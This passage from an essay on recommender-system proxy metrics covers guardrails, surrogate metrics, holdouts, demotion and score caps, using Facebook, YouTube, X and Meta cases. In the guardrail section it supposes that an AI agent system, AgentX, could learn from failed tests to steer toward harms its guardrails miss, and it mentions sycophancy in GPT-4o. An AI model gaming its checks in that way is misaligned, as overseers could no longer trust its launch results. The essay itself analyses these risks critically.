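In one example, a change is meant to increase music listening. Podcast listening is the guardrail metric, because people might replace podcasts with music. The share of users whose app crashes is a deterioration metric.

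A change passes a guardrail only if there is evidence that any loss is smaller than the margin. If the margin is 1% and podcast listening falls by 0.3% in a test with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, the true fall could plausibly be 1.1%, so the change fails. In a larger test with a standard error of 0.2 points, the true fall is unlikely to exceed 0.6%, so the change passes. The rule therefore allows small but real losses. Twenty launches that each reduce podcast listening by 0.3% would together reduce it by nearly 6%.

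Adding guardrails also makes it harder for harmless changes to pass. A harmless change with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails has only an 11% chance of passing them all. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore recommend planning tests around the whole decision. A 98% chance of passing each guardrail would guarantee at least an 80% chance of passing all ten.

Some companies apply their guardrails more flexibly. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that propose changes to a commercial recommender, write the code and judge the A/B tests. The system combines several business goals into one score, so a fall in a single guardrail metric doesn't necessarily block a launch. Severe harm blocks a launch, but a change that causes moderate harm can still launch after an exception review if its benefit is large enough. This makes sense if the measured benefit is real.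 In an extremal failure, however, the exception would relax the rule for unusually large gains in the proxy, which are a reason for more suspicion.

A launch rule also covers only the harms someone thought to measure. For example, OpenAI's launch tests for the GPT-4o update did not measure sycophancy.

### Harm that disappears in an average

Suppose a video app changes its ranking. Satisfaction, rated on a five-point scale, falls by 0.5 points among the 1% of people who watch the most and rises by 0.01 points among everyone else. Average satisfaction rises by about 0.005 points, so a counter-metric based on the average would count slightly in favor of launching the change.

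Even if nobody benefited, the harm would be hard to detect because the average would fall by only 0.005 points. If answers have a standard deviation of 1, the app would need about 627,000 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level. If it surveyed only the heaviest viewers, it would need 63 from each group. Averaging over everyone makes the effect 100 times smaller, which multiplies the number of answers needed by 100 squared, or 10,000.

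Cunningham and colleagues point out that a 1% average change across all users may come from a 10% change for 10% of them. Platforms disagreed about how often this happens. Several frequently saw large differences by country, age or frequency of use, while others thought most ranking changes had roughly the same percentage effect across users. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it, rather than the average across all users.

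The app should identify heavy viewers by how much they watched before the test. If it used viewing during the test, the new ranking could change who counted as a heavy viewer, and the two groups would no longer be comparable.

The harm may also be concentrated in a few items rather than a few people. If everyone occasionally sees a terrible video with a very high ranking score, no subset of users will stand out. A better counter-metric would then be satisfaction with the top 1% of videos by score, scored with the same formula in both groups.

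### When the effect changes direction

Some harms appear only after a launch test ends. Facebook removed some quality terms, which mostly lower the scores of poor content, from the feed ranking for a random group of users. Removing the terms for clickbait and "adsfarm" pages had the biggest effect. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and had seen about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users, according to a 2023 book by the reporter Jeff Horwitz that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Other parts of the ranking system presumably changed during those two years, so the later result may not isolate the effect of removing the terms.

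YouTube's demotion of "trashy" videos followed the same pattern in reverse. Watch time was lower at three weeks but higher by three months. Sigerson and colleagues describe a similar result at Facebook, which began sending people only the notifications it considered relevant. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. Bing ran an experiment that made its search results less relevant. People put more effort into refining their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

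These reversals could happen if a change has an immediate effect and a slower one in the opposite direction. Suppose that allowing more clickbait raises activity by 1% at once, but disappointment eventually lowers it by 1.5%. If half of that loss appears in the first month, and half of what remains in each following month, the result depends on when the platform looks:

| Time since launch | Immediate gain | Loss so far | Net effect |
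|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | +1.0% | −0.4% | +0.6% |
| 1 month | +1.0% | −0.75% | +0.25% |
| 2 months | +1.0% | −1.1% | −0.1% |
| 6 months | +1.0% | −1.5% | −0.5% |

The one-month half-life is realistic, since Sigerson and colleagues report about that figure for the effect of ranking changes on daily active users at social media platforms.

Reversals seem to be rare overall. Participants in the industry workshop behind Sigerson and colleagues' paper thought published work exaggerates how common they are, because reversals make more interesting stories. But the participants listed changes to content quality among the cases where reversals are more likely, and many changes that worsen or correct a ranking proxy are changes to content quality.

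A reversal over time isn't in itself evidence of extremal Goodhart, because clickbait could have driven people away gradually however many clicks it attracted.

### How Google isolated slow effects

Google found a similar conflict between short-term and long-term results in search advertising. Showing more ads can increase revenue at first, but people who see poor ads may learn to ignore ads in general. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how the company measured this learning separately from the immediate effect.

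In one design, Google gave two groups of users different ads for several months, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in click rates had to come from what users had learned during the earlier months. However, this comparison gives no results until the treatment ends.

A second design gave results while the treatment was still running. Each day, Google randomly picked a fresh set of users who normally saw the old ads and showed them the new ones. It compared these users with people who had already been seeing the new ads. Because both groups saw the same ads that day, the difference between them measured the effect of past exposure.

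Hohnhold and colleagues found that users' willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, attribute the change to the relevance of earlier ads and the quality of the pages they led to. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years and says this benefited both users and the business. It also changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for long-term effects.

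### Predicting long-term results

Few companies can run every test for years, so many use surrogate metrics, which predict a long-term result from short-term ones. An analyst might learn from past data how people's visits in their first week relate to their visits six months later, then use that relation to predict six-month visits from the first week of a new test.

This requires an assumption. Once we know a person's short-term behavior, knowing which version of the product they used must not improve our prediction of their long-term result. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, writes this as:

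E[Y | T, S, X] = E[Y | S, X]

Y is the long-term result, T is the version the person used, S is the short-term metric, and X is what the company knew about the person beforehand.

Clickbait can violate this assumption. Suppose that one more click a day normally goes with a 2-point rise in the probability that someone stays on a site. A new ranking adds one click a day by promoting misleading headlines, but the disappointment separately lowers that probability by 3 points. The surrogate predicts a 2-point gain, while the net effect is a 1-point loss.

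Prediction can also fail when a change works entirely through the short-term metric. Suppose that, in past data, people who watched one more hour in their first week made two more visits later, one because of the extra viewing and the other because they were keener to begin with. The surrogate would predict two more visits from a ranking change that adds an hour of viewing, but the change would produce only one, because it doesn't make anyone keener.

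Learning the relation from past experiments avoids some of this confusion between causes. Sigerson and colleagues report that in the Pandora advertising experiment, some estimates from observational data got even the direction of the long-term effect wrong. But few companies have run enough long experiments to learn from.

### What agreement on past tests proves

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) checked surrogate metrics against 1,098 test arms from 200 personalization experiments at Netflix. They used 14 days of data to predict the average daily outcome over 63 days, then compared the conclusions they would have drawn from the prediction with those from the full data.

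The surrogate and the 63-day results led to the same conclusion about 95% of the time. Of the changes that would have been launched based on the surrogate, 79% were also significant improvements after 63 days. These launches would have included 65% of all such improvements and no change that turned out to be significantly harmful.

The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, and a rule that always predicted "no significant effect" would have been right that often. The reported figures are also slightly inconsistent. About 86.5% of the surrogate's results were not significant, so the two sets of results must disagree at least 7.5% of the time, which is more than 95% agreement allows. The first 14 days also made up 22% of the period they were used to predict. Two months is a short test of long-term prediction,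 since Facebook's reversal was reported at two years.

Even perfect agreement on past tests would be weak evidence about launches outside their range. Suppose 200 past changes each moved clicks by less than 1%, and retention always rose with clicks. If retention starts to fall once clicks rise by more than 3%, none of those tests would reveal it. Zero harmful recommendations in 200 independent tests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, and that limit applies only to similar tests.

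In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023) explicitly assume that old and new tests are drawn from the same population. They call this a strong assumption, but found no significant evidence against it in their data, which covered 307 A/B tests of an industrial recommender. Sigerson and colleagues report that surrogates generally work only for experiments of the same type, so one learned from notifications could be very misleading for ranking. One workshop participant warned that a team might notice that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, then send everyone a notification every seven days. This would raise day-7 activity without necessarily affecting day-60 activity.

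Choosing a surrogate also involves a trade-off between sensitivity and closeness to the long-term goal. Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments on a large recommender and found that those that most readily detected a change tended to be less closely related to the company's main long-term goal. By combining metrics, they built proxies that were eight times as sensitive as the goal itself and consistently moved in the same direction as it.

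*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) proposes averaging the effect on a proxy with the measured effect on the company's main goal. The goal gets more weight in larger experiments, where noise matters less. The paper also shows that requiring stronger statistical evidence before a launch favors more precise proxies, which can lead a company to rely more on metrics that may be less closely aligned with its goal.

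A company can also compare rules for deciding which changes to launch by how much long-term benefit each rule would have produced. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) did this with 123 past Netflix tests of changes meant to raise engagement. Netflix adopted a new proxy as a result and had calculated it for 257 tests by the time of the paper.

### Auditing a proxy

*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) proposes checking whether a proxy leads to the right launch decision and whether it indicates the wrong direction of effect for some groups of users. In 80 simulated experiments built from a public advertising dataset and a public short-video dataset, early engagement led to the same decisions as the long-term outcome 98.4% of the time on average.

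But launching everything would have done just as well. The long-term outcome favored launching in all 50 advertising experiments and in 29 of the 30 video experiments, so a rule that used no data would have averaged 98.3% accuracy across the two groups. The simulated experiments also repeated one treatment per dataset, whereas a real platform tests many different changes.

Amudala's fragility measure is more informative. It is the share of cases in which the proxy's effect within a group has the opposite sign to the overall long-term effect, which was 13% in advertising and 68% in video recommendation. Random signs would give about 50%, so the video proxy was a very poor guide within groups, even though it almost always gave the right overall decision. The measure doesn't show whether those groups were worse off, because it doesn't use their own long-term results.

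Chen examined how easily an analyst could detect a failing surrogate. In an email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, the surrogate's estimate had a bias of 24.9%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time. A diagnostic test that compared two estimation methods detected the failure in only 11% of random splits of the data. In an advertising dataset with 14 million users, the diagnostic detected the same type of failure.

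More data doesn't remove this blind spot. In one set of simulations, Chen found a range of failures serious enough to invalidate the surrogate's confidence intervals but too small for the diagnostic to detect in most datasets. On Chen's severity scale, this range was 0.09 to 0.37 with 10,000 users and 0.03 to 0.16 with 100,000. The larger sample made smaller failures detectable, but it also narrowed the confidence intervals, so smaller errors were enough to invalidate them.

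Chen recommends a method that uses the long-term results already available to correct the predictions. Suppose the measured effect among the first people to join a test is −1, but the surrogate predicts +2 for them and +2.2 for everyone in the test. The method starts from −1 and adds part of the 0.2 difference between the two predictions. If it adds half, the estimate is −0.9 instead of +2.2. The method works only if the people with known results resemble the rest, and it can be unreliable when the outcome is rare. In one sample of 30,000 users with few purchases, its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 85% of the time.

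### Comparing all launches with none

A cumulative holdout compares users who received every launch with users who received none, so no one has to predict the effect of each launch. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Collis) describes such a group, which Facebook uses to measure the combined long-term effect of many experiments.

The combined effect of launched changes can be much smaller than the sum of their test results. Suppose the true effects of proposed changes on visits vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1%, and each test adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.2%. If a platform launches every change with a measured gain above 0.33%, the launched changes will average a measured gain of 0.43% but a true gain of only 0.09%. Twenty launches would seem to add 8.6% to visits but would add only 1.7%. This is regressional Goodhart applied to launch decisions,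 and a large enough holdout would reveal it.

A good overall result can hide a bad launch. If 19 launches each raise satisfaction by 0.3% and one lowers it by 3%, the holdout shows a gain of about 2.7%. To find the harmful launch, the platform has to withhold individual changes from other random groups. Facebook's test without most quality terms was of this type, although it removed several terms together.

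The old version is also hard to preserve. Its ranking model may keep learning from people who use the new version, and Sigerson and colleagues note that separating the data can itself create differences. Users in the holdout also see posts from creators who have adapted to the new ranking.

### Harms outside the comparison

A one-year holdout can't detect a harm that takes three years to develop. It also misses people who left before it began, even if an earlier version of the feed drove them away. Short tests tend to include too many highly active users, according to Sigerson and colleagues, and may leave out people who don't visit during the test.

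Slow effects on people's lives are especially hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move measures such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Detecting an effect of 0.01 standard deviations would take about 157,000 survey answers from each group. An effect too small to reach statistical significance may therefore still matter on a platform with a billion users.

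Other harms fall on people outside the test group. Suppose a new ranking encourages 1% of users to write more insulting comments, and everyone on the platform sees those comments. The test and control groups then suffer equally, so the difference between them is zero. Similarly, Google's tests assigned users to different ads, so they couldn't measure how advertisers were affected or would respond.

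A counter-metric can also become a target. A change that harms a guardrail by exactly the permitted margin has a 5% chance of passing a test at the usual significance level, so a team that tries 20 equally harmful versions will probably get at least one through. Automation makes repeated attempts easier. The system in *AgentX* records which changes failed their guardrails and uses those records to guide later proposals. This should help it avoid real harms, but could also steer it towards harms that the guardrails don't detect.

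Retesting the winning version on new users would catch most changes that passed by luck, but not those that improve the counter-metric without reducing the harm. For instance, if a platform counts user reports of abuse, a redesign that makes the report button harder to find will lower the count. A survey asking people whether they had seen abuse could reveal the problem, as long as the team doesn't also need better survey results to launch its changes.

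## Demotion, caps and changed weights

Counter-metrics can block a harmful change, but they don't correct a ranking score that is already misleading. A platform can correct one by demoting certain items (lowering their scores without removing them), capping scores, or changing the weights in the formula.

Mark Zuckerberg made the case for demotion in a November 2018 note, which Facebook later emailed to the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020). Facebook's research suggested that people engage more with content the closer it comes to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". The pattern held for almost every category of content. Photos that came close to breaking the nudity rules got more engagement on average, and so did offensive posts that fell short of Facebook's definition of hate speech.

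Engagement rises as content approaches the line of what Facebook prohibits. Zuckerberg proposed that Facebook train AI systems to detect borderline content and distribute it less the closer it came to that line. Creators would then have no reason to get as close to it as they could.

This works only if the penalty is steep enough. Suppose we measure how provocative a post is from 0 to 10, and the rules forbid anything above 10. A post scores 100 for engagement, plus 10 for each point of provocation. The table shows its final score if the platform takes off 5% or 10% for each point.

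| Provocation | No penalty | 5% per point | 10% per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 150 | 112.5 | 75 |
| 9 | 190 | 104.5 | 19 |

With the 10% penalty, the mildest posts do best. With the 5% penalty, posts in the middle of the scale do best, so creators would still have a reason to provoke people, though less strongly.

Many people suggested moving the line instead. If the rules forbade anything above 8, posts at 8 would be the most engaging, and creators would post close to the new line. Zuckerberg wrote that the pattern seems to exist wherever Facebook draws the line, so a stricter rule leaves the incentive in place. He conceded that moving the line is sometimes worth considering. In this example, it would at least make the worst posts milder.

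The note gives no figures for how much engagement rises near the line or how many people regret engaging. It also describes a type of content rather than a level of the ranking score. If borderline posts disappoint people however much engagement they attract, engagement is a poor proxy for that whole class, as it is for clickbait, and demoting the class makes sense. A cap on scores better suits a proxy that fails at high levels for every type of post.

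### Scores without an upper limit

Demotion can fail when scores have no upper limit. Merrill and Oremus report that a Facebook data scientist discovered in 2019 that this was true of the site's ranking scores. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion. Facebook could penalize a post it considered bad by halving its score, but that left the highest-scoring posts at the top of the feed. One employee called it a "scary thought" that civic demotions were not working.

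Take a feed with five posts, in which the platform has flagged only the rumor:

| Post | Original score | Rumor halved | All scores capped at 500, then rumor halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumor | 1,000,000,000 | 500,000,000 | 250 |
| Wedding photo | 600 | 600 | 500 |
| Local news | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Recipe | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Bus timetable | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Halving the rumor's score still leaves it in first place. The platform would have to halve the score 22 times to get it below the recipe's. If the platform first caps scores at 500, a single halving moves the rumor to fourth place. But if it halved the score before applying the cap, the rumor would end up at 500, and the penalty would have no effect beyond that of the cap.

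The platform could also demote by rank, for example by moving any flagged post down three places. The rumor would land in fourth place whether it had scored a billion or 601. But the rule's effect depends on the other posts. A three-place drop can matter a lot in a feed of five posts and almost not at all in a pool of thousands, where people still see a post unless it falls below the cutoff.

A cap also affects posts that nobody has flagged, which makes it a direct remedy for an extremal failure. In the earlier regime-change example, where value declines above a score of 3, the highest-scoring of 1,000 posts was worth −0.08 on average. A cap at 3 would tie the roughly 17 posts above that score, and one picked at random from them would be worth 0.99 on average. A cap at 2 would raise the average slightly, to 1.16, because the tied group would also include posts just below the turning point,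 which are the most valuable. The platform therefore doesn't need to know exactly where value starts to decline, but a cap slightly below that point works better than one exactly at it.

According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, when the negative predictions for a post outweigh the positive ones, X's published code compresses the post's score into a narrow band just above zero rather than reducing it by a fixed fraction. The post then ranks below every post with a better balance, however large its positive terms were.

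### Live video and political posts

Cutting a weight, as Facebook did with the angry reaction, can also bring down extreme scores. Immediately after the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, the company capped the weight on live video at 60, down from as high as 600. If a live video would have scored 2 without the weight, the old weight could lift it to 1,200, far above the average post, while the cap would limit it to 120. The cut applied to every live video, good or bad. Live video had played a big role in the racial justice protests of 2020 as well as in the riot.

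In 2021 Facebook also stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. Meta later described the change in weaker terms, saying in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2023) that it was "placing less emphasis" on those signals for political content.

According to the same article, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, Meta later demoted all content on "sensitive" topics more harshly. News publishers such as CNN and Fox News got fewer views, and users complained more about misinformation. An internal analysis found that heavy demotions would have a "high and inefficient cost", and by the summer of 2022 Meta had chosen a more gradual approach. The rise in complaints may have had other causes, but penalizing a whole subject demotes reliable reports along with false ones. Changing the weights on comments and shares is more selective, because a political post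 that people would like but not argue about loses little reach.

### Replies to friends on X

On July 13, 2026, X announced a "small tweak" to show people's posts more often to their mutuals (accounts that follow each other). Nikita Bier, then head of product, said the algorithm had lacked information about mutuals and that the replies section had come to feel like a "battleground" with strangers, according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026).

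In August, after leaving the job, Bier made a much larger claim in response to the study that linked replies to posts at odds with users' values. Bier told critics that predicted replies had been the largest contributor to ragebait, and that giving them a "15x boost" on friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. X did not respond when 404 Media asked for comment.

The published code confirms that the weight changed, but not by that factor. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that a predicted reply normally has a weight of 5, and that original posts from mutuals get a bonus of 15. A predicted reply to one of those posts therefore has a weight of 20, four times the usual weight.

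The bonus lowers the rank of other posts. Suppose a user has a 4% chance of replying to a friend's post and a 10% chance of replying angrily to a stranger's. Before the change, replies added 0.20 to the friend's score and 0.50 to the stranger's, or 0.375 after X's discount for accounts the user doesn't follow. Now they add 0.80 to the friend's score, which moves the friend's post above the stranger's. The angry reply still adds as much to the stranger's score as before, and an angry reply to a friend now adds four times as much as it did.

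Nobody outside X has measured the effect on ragebait. In *Twitter Thoughts For You*, the blogger thezvi (2026) had an AI model count the accounts in one feed. Posts from followed accounts made up 37% of the first 300 items after the change, up from 27% in April. Posts from other accounts therefore fell from 73% to 63%, a drop of about 14%. If all the ragebait came from those accounts and made up a constant share of their posts, it would also have fallen by 14%, not by 90%. But the new formula may displace ragebait more than other posts, and a single feed is weak evidence either way. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* also doubted Bier's figure, based on another single feed.

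X has since prepared a more direct correction. It labels posts that seem to push people to reply and, according to its description of the label, ignores predicted replies when ranking them. Mick found in December 2026 that the system now checks these labels for the top 200 candidates, but one switch is missing from the public code, so it isn't certain that the rule is live. The rule would remove the advantage these posts get from predicted replies without changing the rest of their score. A post that infuriates people without asking for replies might still go unlabeled.

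### Borderline videos and sleep reminders

In 2019 YouTube changed its recommendations to demote borderline videos and harmful misinformation. That December it reported that people in the United States were spending, on average, 70% less time watching recommended videos of this kind from channels they didn't subscribe to. Strong demotion can evidently remove most of the viewing that comes from recommendations. But the figure excludes viewing through subscriptions, searches and links from other sites, so it doesn't measure the fall in total viewing.

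It also doesn't show whether viewers liked the replacements better. Few people had called borderline videos satisfying in YouTube's surveys, which suggests that most viewers did prefer the replacements. But human evaluators can overrule those surveys, so the policy also serves an aim other than value to the viewer.

A ranking system also learns from the results of any intervention, which can defeat the intervention's purpose. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports on the sleep-reminder experiment, which ran on a large Chinese video app for a week in the spring of 2022. The platform recorded short videos of 28 celebrities telling viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a constant to these videos' scores for a random group of users, until each user had been shown one reminder. About 18% of that group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control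 group.

Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign. According to the researchers, this happened because the system had been showing some users too few celebrity videos. Those users' reactions to the reminders revealed their interest, and the system then showed them other celebrity content.

This was a boost, and a demotion may not have the opposite effects. When a platform demotes a type of post, its system collects fewer reactions to that type and may take longer to detect a change in people's interest. The system may also replace those posts with similar ones that the penalty doesn't cover. A test of a demotion should therefore track what replaces the demoted posts and continue after the system has retrained.

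### What Meta kept after January 2025

Meta gave up part of this approach in January 2025, when it ended its fact-checking program in the United States and told its ranking teams to stop penalizing misinformation there, according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* (2025). Meta's own analyses had found that its classifiers could reduce the reach of hoaxes by more than 90%. The company also said it was dropping most demotions of posts that its systems predicted might break its rules, and would require greater confidence for the rest.

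According to the change log of its *Content Distribution Guidelines*, Meta removed fourteen guidelines in July 2025, including those for ad farms, low-quality comments, unoriginal news articles, sensationalist health content and posts whose spread looked suspicious. The ad farm penalty had been one of the two penalties that mattered most in Facebook's long test without quality terms.

Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*, updated the same day, still states the general policy of reducing the distribution of problematic and low-quality content in everyone's feed. The fourteen removed guidelines don't include those on clickbait or borderline content. The January statement about posts that might break the rules doesn't obviously cover borderline posts, which by definition comply with the rules.

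### Errors, hidden judgments and lost reach

Meta justified its retreat partly by citing its error rate. *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes Zuckerberg as saying that there were "just too many mistakes and too much censorship". In his 2018 note, he had already admitted that human reviewers got more than one case in ten wrong. EFF, a digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging causes mistakes, and pointed to reports that Meta had heavily restricted LGBTQ+ content in error.

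Mistaken demotions are especially common when the target is rare. Suppose 1% of posts are borderline, and a classifier flags 90% of those and 5% of all others. Out of 10,000 posts, it flags 90 borderline ones and 495 acceptable ones, so 85% of its demotions are mistakes. With a higher threshold, it might flag 60% of borderline posts and 0.5% of the others. Mistakes then fall to 45% of demotions, but the classifier misses 40 borderline posts instead of 10.

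Platforms can reduce the harm from such errors without abandoning demotion. Meta says that the size of a reduction may depend on how confident it is. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that Meta was starting to deploy more advanced AI to make enforcement more accurate. X accepts more false alarms for posts by strangers than for posts by people the user follows, and it skips 26 of its visibility checks for posts by people the user follows. A wrongly flagged author may therefore lose new readers but can still reach existing followers.

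Critics also object that demotion hides a judgment about speech. An author whose post drops 200 places may think nobody was interested, but would know something had happened if the post disappeared. FIRE, an American free-speech organization, argues that platforms should moderate political speech by narrow, well-defined rules that they can enforce consistently. A penalty for borderline posts is hard to reconcile with that standard because it applies to posts that the written rules allow.

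The platforms have responded mainly with disclosure. Facebook's *Sharing Our Content Distribution Guidelines* (2021) announced a public list of what the company demotes, with a log of changes. Kumari reports that X is testing a page where some users can see the labels on their own accounts and posts. X has not published the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that spammers would use them to evade detection. An author who sees a label therefore still can't check the reasoning behind it.

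Legitimate material loses reach too, as the news publishers' posts did. Platformer argues that people can still post a demoted hoax and that demotion only withholds free amplification. That is a good argument for demoting a false story about the pope endorsing a candidate, but a weaker one for demoting an accurate report that a classifier has mistaken for sensationalism. Any ranking also favors some posts over others. When Facebook weighted live video at 600, every photo and text post lost reach to it, and the people who posted them had no more say in that than people whose posts are demoted.

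In his 2018 note, Zuckerberg proposed penalizing borderline content by default and letting users turn the penalty off. This would answer much of the objection about speech. But anyone who turned it off would go back to a feed that promotes borderline posts because people engage with them, including posts those people would later say they disliked.
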